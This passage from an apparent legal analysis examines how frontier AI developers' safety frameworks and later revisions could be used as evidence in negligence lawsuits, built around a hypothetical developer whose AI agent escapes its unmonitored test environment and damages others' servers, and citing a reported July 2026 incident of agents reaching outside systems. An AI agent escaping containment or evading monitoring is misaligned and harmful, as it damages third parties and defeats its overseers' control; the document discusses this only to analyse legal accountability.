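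| Statement of aim | "We broadly expect to lead the industry" | Anthropic | Almost nothing |

Some early frameworks consisted largely of aims. The draft of xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) listed safeguards that xAI "may potentially utilize" and left the choice of benchmarks to a future version. A plaintiff could hardly prove that xAI had breached this wording, because it did not commit xAI to using any of the listed safeguards.

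A clause can be worded as a conditional commitment but leave the developer to judge whether the condition is met. OpenAI writes that it won't deploy its most capable models until it has built safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but a group of its own leaders assesses what is sufficient, and top management can reject the group's recommendation. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review of the document, objects that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Another review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, reaches a similar view of that company's April update, which it considers an improvement that still relies on internal judgment with limited outside accountability. These reviewers were assessing safety policies, not evidence for a trial, but if specialists can't tell whether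 a developer has kept a promise, jurors will have trouble too.

The firmest commitments are mostly about procedure. Anthropic promises to show unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees and to commission a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, "not substantive outcomes". Google DeepMind promises to review its framework at least once a year. A breach of these promises would be easy to prove but would rarely help an injured person, because a late report does not itself cause harm, such as an agent escaping its test environment. One exception is Anthropic's promise that its filters against chemical and biological misuse will be "at least as robust as" an earlier set it had built. Engineers could test both sets and compare the results.

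A conditional commitment may also never apply. Google DeepMind requires its deployment safeguards against misuse only for models it releases outside the company, not for internal use or further development, so a similar clause wouldn't cover D's test. Other conditions are in the definitions. The Preparedness Framework addresses "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A few broken servers fall far below that threshold, so a developer with a similar definition could deny that it had broken its framework.

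### Safeguards that depend on competitors

All three developers also let their competitors' behaviour affect what they promise, but they do it differently.

Under its safety policy, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These steps leave a record, so a developer that quietly relaxed its safeguards couldn't use the clause as an excuse.

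Google DeepMind treats competitors' safeguards as one factor in deciding whether a risk is acceptable. If other available models are equally capable and poorly protected, releasing one more may add little risk.

Anthropic has three commitments that can make it more careful:

- If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
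- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it does.
- If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make "a significant effort" to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

A plaintiff would struggle to prove a breach of any of these commitments, because they would need evidence of what Anthropic knew about other companies. Anthropic expects that it will often lack enough information to tell whether a commitment applies. The third commitment could still help a plaintiff show that a precaution was feasible, because a developer that has promised to look out for affordable improvements elsewhere can't easily say that it never considered a competitor's monitoring system.

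Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a company can't excuse carelessness by pointing to careless competitors. But the reasoning behind these clauses has some force under Hand's formula, because a precaution is worth only the harm it prevents. Suppose a filter on D's chatbot costs $1 million a year and blocks users who would otherwise cause $5 million of damage. If nine in ten of those users would switch to a competitor's unfiltered chatbot and do the same damage, the filter prevents only $500,000 of harm, and Hand's formula doesn't require it.

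That argument doesn't work for an escape. The server owner's loss came from D's agent, and monitoring that agent would have been just as useful if no other developer had monitored its own. Google DeepMind's text reflects a similar distinction. It lists the protections on other companies' models as a factor in judging safeguards against misuse, but not in judging safeguards against misaligned models, which might cause harm on their own.

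### Advice to the whole industry

Anthropic's policy has a table with its own plans in one column and its recommendations for all frontier developers in another. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following [the recommendations] unilaterally". The previous generation of the policy had no such split, and Anthropic described that whole document as "a public commitment". The split makes it harder to accuse the company of breaking its word, since it never promised to follow all of the recommendations.

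Such advice may nevertheless be better evidence of reasonable care than a promise. The Indiana court objected to the Wal-Mart manual on the ground that a company may set itself a higher standard than the law does. A company that tells a whole industry what to do can't make that objection so easily, because it is no longer describing its own unusual caution. Google DeepMind calls its recommended security levels its assessment of "the minimum appropriate level of security" for the field. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star", but it also gives the firmer opinion that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run".

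Developers can reply that a precaution may be pointless for one company even if it makes sense for all of them together. Google DeepMind writes that its recommendations will work only if the entire field follows them, and Anthropic argues that a developer that stopped alone might leave the lead to less careful companies. The reply is fair if the precaution is a pause in development, or very expensive security that rivals would not match. It would be a poor reply from D, because monitoring protects other people's servers even if D is the only company doing it.

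A recommendation can also be mistaken or ahead of current practice. Anthropic calls its industry recommendations ambitious, and a judge in New York might infer from this that they exceed ordinary care.

### Rights to amend

Nearly every developer reserves the right to change its framework. Anthropic calls its policy "a living document". Microsoft expects its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) to be "revised significantly over time". xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) says the company plans to "continuously review and adjust" it. Six months later, xAI published the 2026 version, which it describes as its "current understanding".

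Reserving the right to amend a promise does not amend it. D's promise was in force when the agent escaped, and the engineer did not change D's policy by switching off the monitoring. At Anthropic, for example, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, the board approves them, and the company publishes the new version by the day it takes effect. A reserved right to amend weakens a claim that somebody was entitled to rely on the promise indefinitely, but it has little bearing on what D's engineers thought necessary on the day of the test.

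### Disclaimers

Disclaimers of legal effect state that a document creates no rights or duties. Employers learned to include them in staff handbooks. In *Woolley v. Hoffmann-La Roche* (1985), the New Jersey Supreme Court held that a handbook's promises about dismissal could bind an employer as a contract, but that a clear and prominent disclaimer would prevent this. The rule makes sense for contracts because they depend on agreement, and staff have no agreement to enforce if their employer plainly tells them it is making no promise.

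The duty to take reasonable care doesn't depend on agreement, so D can't remove it by adding a disclaimer to its website. A disclaimer also doesn't change most of what a document proves. If a factory manager writes "this memo creates no legal obligations" above a warning about a gas leak, the memo is still evidence that the manager knew about the leak. The California court reasoned similarly in *Dillenbeck*, where it made no difference whether the police called their bulletins rules or lessons.

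However, a disclaimer can affect how much weight the document deserves. Suppose D had written beside its promise, "We monitor these tests continuously to collect research data, and a shorter check would be enough for safety." Jurors would have good reason to think the promise went beyond ordinary care, and D could insist that they read that sentence along with the promise. A standard paragraph on the last page, saying that everything in the framework exceeds what the law requires, would be much less persuasive because jurors would learn nothing from it about monitoring. New York judges should also be wary of such a paragraph. If it could settle whether a rule was stricter than the law, a company could keep any rule from the jury by labelling it that way.

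Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework contains a handbook-style disclaimer, but both companies limit their promises in other ways. Anthropic "cannot make guarantees" about attackers who keep adapting, and OpenAI warns readers not to treat its examples of safeguards as "a definitive checklist". OpenAI also says its Preparedness Framework covers situations in which "our internal practices go beyond current legal requirements". A defence lawyer in New York would quote that passage, but it compares OpenAI's practices with new laws on frontier AI, and a company can go beyond those laws and still fall short of reasonable care.

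### Aspirational language in court

In *Meyers*, the nursing home case, the Michigan Supreme Court discussed an earlier hospital case, *Gallagher*, in which aspirational or administrative guidelines had received no weight. An aspirational guideline describes what a hospital would like to achieve, so falling short of it may not be careless. An administrative guideline covers matters such as paperwork, so breaking it may not endanger anyone. The standing order on vomiting was neither, since it told a nurse to take a specific step for a patient's safety.

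Safety frameworks are vulnerable on both grounds. Their firmest clauses tend to be administrative, such as reporting deadlines, while many of their safety clauses are aspirational. D's original promise, like the standing order, falls between these two kinds of clause.

People who sue over the promise itself face a related problem called puffery, which is praise so general that no reasonable person would rely on it. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 after an investigation into his conduct under the company's published code of conduct. Shareholders argued that the code had misled them. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the claim in 2017 because such a code is aspirational and doesn't imply that everyone will obey it. An investor who sued D for aiming to be "a leader in safe AI" would probably lose for the same reason.

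Safety claims become riskier for a company when it backs them with factual statements. After a 2010 explosion killed 29 men at a Massey Energy coal mine in West Virginia, shareholders sued over the company's statements about its commitment to safety and its low injury rate. A federal judge let the case proceed in 2012. The injury rate could be checked for accuracy, and the company had repeatedly told investors that safety came first. D's statement that it "monitors all cyber tests" can also be checked, so it would be closer to Massey's injury rate than to Hewlett-Packard's code.

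Discretionary clauses can mislead people too. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, can still mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about how it formed that opinion. One of the Court's examples was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. D would have a similar problem if it told investors "we assess that our containment is adequate" when nobody had tested the containment. Warning investors that safeguards might fail would help D, but not if the safeguards had already failed.

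Puffery is a defence to an accusation of misleading someone. The server owner isn't accusing D of that, so D can't defeat the negligence claim just by showing that nobody should have believed its framework. That argument would also be awkward to make to a jury. D can still argue that a vague clause proves little about what a careful developer would do.

### Giving vague text a definite meaning

A company usually has more detailed rules beneath its framework. In discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents before trial, the owner could ask for the procedures that D's engineers used. If the published text called for "appropriate monitoring" and an internal checklist included "monitor on before every cyber run", the owner would have a definite rule to offer as evidence, but a Virginia judge would probably exclude it because it would face the same objections as any other internal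 rule.

The published frameworks also show which documents to request. OpenAI prepares reports on how a model could cause severe harm, which safeguards address each possibility and how well they work. When OpenAI accepts a model's remaining risks, it records its reasons, including the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which those reasons might no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurred and caused an accident, the record would be strong evidence of foreseeability. Anthropic investigates staff reports that it has broken its policy, documents the findings and updates its board every quarter.

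An expert can also explain what "appropriate" means to people who run such tests. The expert needs a source besides D's framework, or the explanation will be circular, like the opinion about trailer inspections in the Texas trucking case.

D's past behaviour may be the simplest guide. If D had kept the monitoring on in 200 earlier tests and switched it off only for this one, jurors could infer that D itself considered monitoring appropriate. If D had often run short tests without monitoring, it could argue that its promise had never covered them, but the owner could present the same history as a long habit of carelessness.

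OpenAI's recent practice shows how much detail a developer can later add to a general clause. Its framework did not specify in advance what safeguards a model at the Critical level would need. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed a model at that level for the first time and described the safeguards it required. Constantin reported that the company's new monitoring added about 20 percent to computing costs. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for each stage: sandboxed environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model, and protections against misuse and misalignment after release. In a later case, a lawyer could use these details to show what OpenAI had come to regard as sufficient and what it cost, but they are less useful for judging an earlier accident.

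A clause that is no help in proving breach can still prove that the developer knew about a risk. OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk is vague, but OpenAI describes the risk specifically. It warns that a model able to get around safeguards "such as sandboxing or monitoring services" could undermine the company's ability to track other risks. A developer that had published that warning could hardly claim that it had never thought of an agent escaping from a sandbox.

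### Three weaker versions of D's promise

D's lawyers could have weakened its promise in at least three ways before D published it:

| Version | Wording | Proof of breach | Proof of feasibility | Proof of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | "We will continuously monitor tests of models with high cyber capability if other leading developers do so." | Depends on other developers | Strong | Moderate |
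| Discretionary | "We will apply appropriate isolation and monitoring when testing models with high cyber capability." | Some, because D had no monitoring at all | Moderate | Moderate |
| Aim | "We aim to lead the industry in the safe testing of models with high cyber capability." | Almost none | Almost none | Slight |

The conditional version protects D less than it seems to. D's ability to monitor its tests doesn't depend on whether other developers monitor theirs, so D must have believed that continuous monitoring was possible. The owner would have to prove that other leading developers monitored continuously, but a careful lawyer would look for that evidence anyway, because it is the best way to show that the original promise was not unusually strict.

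With the discretionary version, much depends on how D failed. If D had checked its agent every ten minutes and the agent had escaped between checks, jurors couldn't tell from the word "appropriate" whether D had broken its promise. But D had switched the monitoring off completely, which is hard to describe as appropriate monitoring. The owner could also ask who had decided that no monitoring was needed. D would have a reasonable defence if an engineer had considered the question and written down a sensible reason. If nobody had considered it, D could not rely on its discretion, because it would not have exercised the judgment it promised.

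The aim gives the owner very little evidence. It suggests D knew such tests could be unsafe, but not how, and it doesn't mention isolation or monitoring. The owner would have to build the case from D's test results, its internal procedures and expert testimony. If D had a report that the same agent had escaped once in 50 runs, that might well be enough.

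## Policies revised after an accident

Suppose three weeks after its agent escapes, D publishes a second version of its framework, which promises that any cyber test will stop automatically if its monitoring goes off. The server owner would like the jury to see this version, because jurors may think D wouldn't have added the shut-off unless it had been careless before. But the shut-off is a subsequent remedial measure, a step that would have made an earlier harm less likely, and American courts generally don't let a plaintiff use such a step to prove negligence.

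### The federal rule and its reasons

Federal Rule of Evidence 407, *Subsequent Remedial Measures*, bars evidence of remedial measures taken after an accident if a party offers it to prove negligence, other culpable conduct, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning. The judge may admit the same evidence for another purpose, such as attacking a witness's credibility (impeachment) or, if the parties dispute the point, proving ownership, control, or the feasibility of a precaution.

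The committee that drafted the rule gave two reasons for it in notes printed with the US Code's *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures* (2010). The first is that a repair isn't an admission of fault, since a company may want to prevent another accident even if the last one was nobody's fault or the plaintiff's own. The committee quoted Baron Bramwell, an English judge who in 1869 rejected the idea that the world must have been "foolish before" because it "gets wiser as it gets older". But the committee accepted that a repair is still some evidence of earlier carelessness, so it relied mainly on the second reason, that companies might put off repairs if plaintiffs could use them in court.

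D probably would not put off this repair. If D changed nothing and a second agent escaped, the first escape would be evidence that D had known of the danger, so any competent lawyer would tell D to fix its monitoring. The committee's worry makes more sense for the framework itself, because D could fix the monitoring quietly and leave the published text unchanged.

A court could still admit the new version under one of the exceptions. In one case that the committee cited, a road contractor put out warning signs after an accident, and the court admitted this to show that the contractor controlled that stretch of road. If D claimed that a cloud computing company had controlled the test environment, the owner could likewise point out that D itself had been able to add the shut-off. D can avoid the feasibility exception by conceding that the shut-off was possible all along.

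The impeachment exception is harder to limit. The Illinois Supreme Court has noted that every defendant denies being negligent, so if a denial were enough to make evidence of a later repair admissible, the exception would defeat the rule. In that case, a driver blamed an accident on missing road signs, and the township later added some. The driver couldn't use the new signs to impeach the township's witnesses, because the township hadn't exaggerated the road's safety. D's engineer could therefore probably say "we thought the test was safe" without making the second version admissible, but saying "nobody could have made that test any safer" would risk making it so.

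### California and defective products

California's version, section 1151 of its Evidence Code, makes later precautions inadmissible to prove "negligence or culpable conduct in connection with the event", according to FindLaw's *California Code, Evidence Code*. Unlike the federal rule, it doesn't mention defective products.

The Supreme Court of California decided *Ault v. International Harvester Co* (1974) on the basis of that omission. Darrell Ault was a passenger in a Scout, an off-road vehicle, when it left a mountain road at 10 to 15 miles an hour and fell 500 feet into a canyon. He argued that the aluminum gear box had broken from metal fatigue and sent the vehicle out of control. The manufacturer said the gear box broke in the fall. Three years after the accident, the manufacturer switched to malleable iron, and Ault's lawyers told the jury about the change. The jury awarded him $700,000.

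The court upheld the award. Section 1151 didn't apply to Ault's strict liability claim because the claim didn't depend on carelessness. The court also doubted that excluding the evidence would make products safer, because a company that makes tens of thousands of vehicles won't leave a dangerous part in all of them, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep a jury from hearing about a change.

Justice Clark argued in dissent that carmakers change hundreds of things every year to save money or attract buyers, and that jurors who hear about only one of these changes may treat it as an admission of fault. His objection is stronger for AI developers, which constantly update their models and safeguards. But a judge can address much of it by requiring evidence that the change was related to the alleged defect.

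*Ault* wouldn't help the server owner's negligence claim, but it could help a customer who brings a product defect claim over a released agent. The customer would do better in state court, because a 1997 amendment extended the federal rule to defect claims. If the customer sued in state court for both negligence and a defect, the judge would have to tell jurors to consider the later change only on the defect claim.

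Advocate Magazine's *Subsequent remedial measures* calls California's exclusion of such measures from evidence "actually quite narrow". The exclusion still matters in ordinary negligence cases. In *McIntyre v. Colonies-Pacific, LLC* (California Court of Appeal, 2014), the owner of a shopping center had hired a security service after an armed robbery at a jewelry store there. The trial judge kept the hiring from the jury, which found for the owner.

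### Policy changes, discipline and investigations

A change of policy can be a remedial measure even without a physical repair. The federal committee wrote that courts had already excluded evidence of "changes in company rules" and of the discharge of employees, and that the rule's wording was broad enough to cover both.

But the change must be one that would have made the earlier harm less likely. D's first version already promised continuous monitoring, and someone switched the monitoring off anyway. If the second version only repeated the promise in firmer language, the owner could argue that it would have made no difference and so wasn't remedial. An automatic shut-off is different because it would probably have ended the test before the agent got out. To keep the second version from the jury, D has to argue that it would have helped. That sounds damaging, but D can make the argument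 to the judge while the jury is out of the room.

Daniel Bulger lost his verdict against the Chicago Transit Authority on appeal for two reasons, one of which was that the jury had heard how the agency disciplined the bus driver. A transportation manager had interviewed the driver, charged him with breaking several internal rules and sent him for a day of retraining. The Illinois court held that the charges and the retraining were remedial measures, and that Bulger's side had used them to prove negligence.

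Bulger had relied on an earlier Illinois case in which the transit authority retrained every driver who hit a pedestrian at an intersection. The court there admitted the evidence, partly because a lawsuit is unlikely to discourage automatic retraining. In Bulger's case the manager had a choice, so there was a real risk of discouraging him. If D suspends every engineer involved in an escape, the suspension doesn't show whether a particular engineer was careless. Oddly, under this distinction it would still be easier to admit than a suspension that D decided on after looking at the facts.

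The Illinois court also distinguished the facts an investigation uncovers from its conclusions. D's incident report might record that the monitoring went off at 2:10 and that the agent left the test environment at 2:31. Those facts would be admissible if the owner proved them properly. The report's opinion that the engineer broke D's rules would not be admissible, at least as proof of negligence. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Guide to Evidence Section 407. Subsequent remedial measures* (2026) says that courts there have similarly extended the rule to the results of a defendant's investigation into an accident's causes.

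The wording of the federal rule supports the opposite view. A report doesn't make an accident less likely until somebody acts on it, so the report isn't itself a measure. Federal courts have often accepted this argument. The owner would then get the report's account of what went wrong, with D's recommendations for the future blacked out. This seems the better reading of the rule, although the Illinois court had a fair point that staff may investigate less frankly if a plaintiff can quote their conclusions.

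Illinois courts also admit evidence of post-accident safety measures that a government authority required the defendant to take, because excluding it wouldn't encourage anyone to take such measures voluntarily. If a regulator ordered D to install the shut-off, the owner could try to use this exception.

### Changes made for other reasons

Developers revise their frameworks for many reasons, and federal courts disagree about whether the reason for a change affects its admissibility as evidence. *Limiting Limited Liability* (McQuillan 2023) compares two medical cases. In one, Denise Chlopek used a cooling device on her foot continuously after surgery, suffered permanent tissue damage and lost most of a toe. The manufacturer later added a warning against using the device continuously for more than twelve hours a day. Chlopek argued that the new label had nothing to do with safety or her injury.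 In 2007 the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the manufacturer's motive was irrelevant and excluded the label from evidence.

Steven Johns sued the makers of a hernia mesh, who wanted to exclude evidence of what they had done after his surgery. In 2021 a federal judge in Ohio refused, because the rule against such evidence requires some causal connection between the injury and the later measure. Without that requirement, the judge wrote, the rule could cover even a change made ten years later.

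McQuillan prefers the Ohio approach because it limits how far the exclusion can grow. But the Seventh Circuit's reading is closer to the text, which doesn't mention motive. Judges applying it also don't have to work out why a company acted, which is rarely for only one reason. A change made ten years later is weak evidence of earlier carelessness anyway, so a judge can usually exclude it as irrelevant or confusing without stretching the rule.

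A developer might also improve its safeguards before it learns that anyone has been hurt. *Who Knew?*, by Boyko and Vacca, examines this problem. It could easily arise with AI, since an agent might damage a stranger's computers weeks before anyone traces the damage to its developer. In 2010, Arizona's highest court applied the exclusion to improvements made before the defendant knew of the injury, reasoning that fear of claims from people not yet known could also discourage improvements. Under the Ohio approach, D would have trouble showing any connection between an improvement and an escape it hadn't heard of.

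### Two versions and two accidents

The order of events matters most if there is more than one accident. Suppose that D's year goes like this:

- **March 2:** D publishes version 1, which promises isolation and continuous monitoring.
- **May 11:** With the monitoring off, an agent escapes and damages the first owner's servers.
- **May 20:** D finishes its incident report and suspends the engineer.
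- **June 1:** D publishes version 2, which adds the automatic shut-off.
- **August 17:** D runs a test without connecting the shut-off. The monitoring fails, and the agent damages a second owner's servers.

Version 2 came after the first owner's loss but before the second owner's. The federal committee explained in 1997 that Rule 407 covers only changes made after the occurrence that caused the damage at issue in the lawsuit. Comments published by the Minnesota Legislature cite state decisions that agree. Rule 407 therefore doesn't stop the second owner from offering version 2, which would be the best document in the case because D promised in it the precaution that D left out. California's section 1151 should work the same way, because the "event" in the second lawsuit is the August escape.

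| What D wrote or did | First owner's trial | Second owner's trial |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | Not barred | Not barred, although D had replaced it |
| Facts in the incident report | Not barred | Not barred |
| The report's conclusions and the suspension | Barred as proof of negligence in Illinois; courts differ on the conclusions | Not barred, and useful for showing what D knew |
| Version 2 | Barred as proof of negligence; allowed on feasibility if D disputes it | Not barred |

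The table covers only the rule on later remedial measures, so a New York or Virginia judge might still exclude either version under the state's limits on internal rules. Massachusetts law may also be less favorable to the second owner, since the state's guide describes earlier remedial measures as admissible for the same purposes as later ones, such as showing notice and feasibility.

The first owner can still use version 1 as evidence, because it was in force on the day of the escape. The owner's lawyer should save a copy and avoid asking witnesses questions such as "Is that still your policy?", which would invite an answer about version 2.

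If the two owners sued together, the same jury would have to use version 2 for the second claim but disregard it for the first. That would be difficult, so D would have a good argument for separate trials.

Drafts and board minutes can show that a company decided on a change before the accident. Suppose D's board had decided on April 27 that every cyber test needed an automatic shut-off, but the company hadn't published the decision by May 11. Because the decision came before the escape, the rule probably wouldn't bar it, even if it barred the document published in June. The first owner should ask for board minutes and drafts of version 2 as well as the published text.

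### Revisions that weaken a policy

Suppose that version 2 had replaced continuous monitoring with a check every hour. That change wouldn't have made the May escape less likely, so it wouldn't be a remedial measure, and the rule wouldn't exclude evidence of it. The judge would still consider whether the evidence was relevant and whether it was unfairly prejudicial.

The first owner would gain little from the weaker version. Cutting a safeguard in June doesn't show that D was careless in May, and evidence of the cut might only make jurors angry. D might want to use the weaker version itself, as evidence that continuous monitoring had proved impractical. But the hearsay rule generally prevents a party from offering its own statement in its own favour, so D would need a witness to explain the change and answer questions about why it came three weeks after an accident.

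Version 1 would now help the second owner more than version 2. Version 1 would show that D had once considered continuous monitoring practical, and the May escape would show that D knew what could happen without it. D could answer that it had learned something in between, for example that the monitoring spoiled test results.

Many revisions are stricter in some places and looser in others. A judge should assess such a document clause by clause, excluding the improvements that relate to the accident and treating the rest as ordinary evidence.

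### Anthropic's revisions

Anthropic's policy has changed in both directions. Its first version, published by Anthropic (2023), committed the company to pause scaling or delay deployment "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with its safety procedures. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the commitment to pause survived through version 2.2, which took effect in May 2025. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes what happened at each step, and the main changes were these:

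| Version | Date | Stricter | Looser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | New reports on capabilities and safeguards | Full testing every six months of improvements instead of every three |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programs | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | | One security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
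| 3.0 | February 2026 | Regular Risk Reports and a public safety roadmap | No general commitment to pause unilaterally |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Says Anthropic may pause even where no commitment requires it | |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | An oversight trust can request outside reviews and approve reviewers | |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Must disclose when it redacts Risk Reports | Fewer staff need receive the unredacted reports |

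Version 3.3, from May 2026, mainly revised a threshold for biological and chemical weapons. The log doesn't give an accident as the reason for any of these revisions. Anthropic also posts marked-up comparisons of recent versions on its website, so a plaintiff wouldn't have to search for the changes.

The February 2026 rewrite attracts the most attention because it removed the general commitment to pause, though narrower promises to delay remain. That removal isn't a remedial measure, since dropping a commitment to stop doesn't make an injury less likely. Someone injured in late 2025 would offer as evidence version 2.2, the policy then in force, and Rule 407 wouldn't exclude it. Anthropic might want jurors to hear its reasons for the change. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds had turned out to be more ambiguous than expected, and that the safeguards for more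 capable models might be impossible for one company to implement alone.

In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had been able to put an earlier set of safeguards, known as ASL-3, in place "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". The plaintiff would want to use this statement, and the rule probably doesn't cover it because it is about cost and isn't itself a new precaution. It would be good evidence of feasibility if the lawsuit was about one of those safeguards, but it wouldn't show that a pause was affordable.

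Somebody injured after February 2026 would offer the old policy to show what Anthropic had once thought necessary. Again the rule on later measures wouldn't apply, because Anthropic changed the policy before the injury. But the old commitment would carry less weight, since Anthropic had already withdrawn it and published its reasons.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Lotz (2026) also reported a delay in training in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anyone injured by an earlier model would want jurors to consider why the company hadn't paused sooner, and Anthropic would object to their considering it.

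Under the Seventh Circuit's approach, a court would exclude evidence of the pause if a similar pause would have prevented the injury, whatever the company's motive. Under the Ohio approach, the plaintiff could argue that the pause wasn't a response to any particular injury. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents Anthropic's steps as a voluntary start on rules that its chief executive wants for the whole industry. A judge might still exclude the evidence as more confusing than helpful, because a pause that made sense for the models of November 2026 might not have made sense for weaker ones.

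### OpenAI's changes after July 2026

OpenAI's changes look much more like ordinary remedial measures. In July 2026 its agents reached outside systems in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By August OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules, and between then and November it also changed how it monitored and contained its models.

People harmed in July would want to show jurors these changes. Both the federal rule and section 1151 would probably exclude the changes as proof of negligence, even under the Ohio approach, because they are so closely connected to the incident. OpenAI could strengthen its position by conceding that it could have taken the same precautions in July. If it argued that tighter monitoring had been impractical, the plaintiffs could respond with evidence of what it did in September and what that cost. In *Ault*, the Supreme Court of California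 noted that a change made soon after an accident may well show that the improvement was feasible at the time, and two months would probably count as soon.

The plaintiffs could argue that a finding of gaps in the old monitoring isn't a measure, because it describes how things stood before the change. In a court that followed the Illinois decision, they would do better to prove those gaps with logs and witnesses than with OpenAI's own conclusions.

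Someone harmed in December 2026 could, like the second server owner, use OpenAI's newer rules as evidence against it. OpenAI might also want the jury to see those rules if it had followed them.

### Protections for minors

Chatbot companies added protections for minors after young users died. A family suing over a death that happened before the change would want the jury to know about it, and the company would want that evidence excluded.

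The result would depend on the claim and the court. If the family sued only for negligence, they couldn't use the new protections to prove that the company had been careless, but they could use them to show that protecting minors was feasible if the company denied it. If the family also claimed that the chatbot was a defective product, a California state court that agreed it was a product could admit the change under *Ault*. A federal court would generally exclude the change on both claims. It would also exclude a new warning as proof that the company should have warned users earlier, as the Seventh Circuit did with the label in *Chlopek*.

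A family whose child died after the change could freely use it as evidence. The important fact for them might be that the company had introduced an age check but hadn't made it work. When many families sue one company, the lawyers need the date of each injury and each change, because the same announcement may be admissible for one family but not for another.

Companies sometimes want to tell jurors about their new protections to make a good impression, but this is risky. If an executive describes the company's current safeguards for children, the family's lawyer will probably ask when they began, and the judge may decide that the company has given up its right to object to the question.

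## Laws that require developers to publish and follow a framework

D voluntarily promised continuous monitoring, and until 2026 no American statute required a developer to keep such a promise. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026, and requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

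These laws give legal force to promises that no legislature wrote or approved. The state requires D to have a framework, lets D decide what to promise in it, and then requires D to keep those promises and not mislead anyone about them. If D's engineer switches off the monitoring, D has broken state law as well as its own rule.

### What the three laws require

All three laws apply to developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Only a "large frontier developer" needs a framework, meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. We assume from here on that D is a large frontier developer.

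Under SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework covering ten subjects. These include capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments, the security of unreleased models and the response to incidents. It must also describe how it manages risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. But the law doesn't prescribe specific thresholds or safeguards, so D could probably satisfy it by promising to check its test logs once a month.

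The framework must address "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or evading its developer's or user's control.

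The New York and Illinois laws copy most of this wording. The main differences concern dates, penalties and audits:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Framework duty begins | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| Maximum penalty for breaking the framework | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
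| Who can seek the penalty | The attorney general | The attorney general | The attorney general |
| Private lawsuits under the law | Mentioned only for whistleblowers | No private right of action | No private right of action |
| Existing rights and remedies | Not limited | Not limited | Not limited |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From January 1, 2028 |

The 2026 amendment cut New York's penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. However, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to describe their practices "in detail", words that California left out. That wording could lead developers to make promises definite enough for a jury to use. The New York act also preserves a developer's right to argue that somebody else was responsible for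 the harm.

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must describe any material deviations from the law's requirements, and the developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. A published finding that D often ran tests unmonitored would be excellent evidence that D knew about the problem before the next escape. However, auditors may be hard to find. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, and safety researchers may lack auditing experience. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), discussing proposals for wider rules, also says that certified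 assessors don't yet exist.

A developer can still change its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If D's agent escaped on May 11, D might claim in court that it had dropped the monitoring promise on May 10 and hadn't yet published the change. The server owner would then want to see D's dated drafts and approvals, because the decision would look invented if nobody had recorded it until after the escape.

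### Federal law

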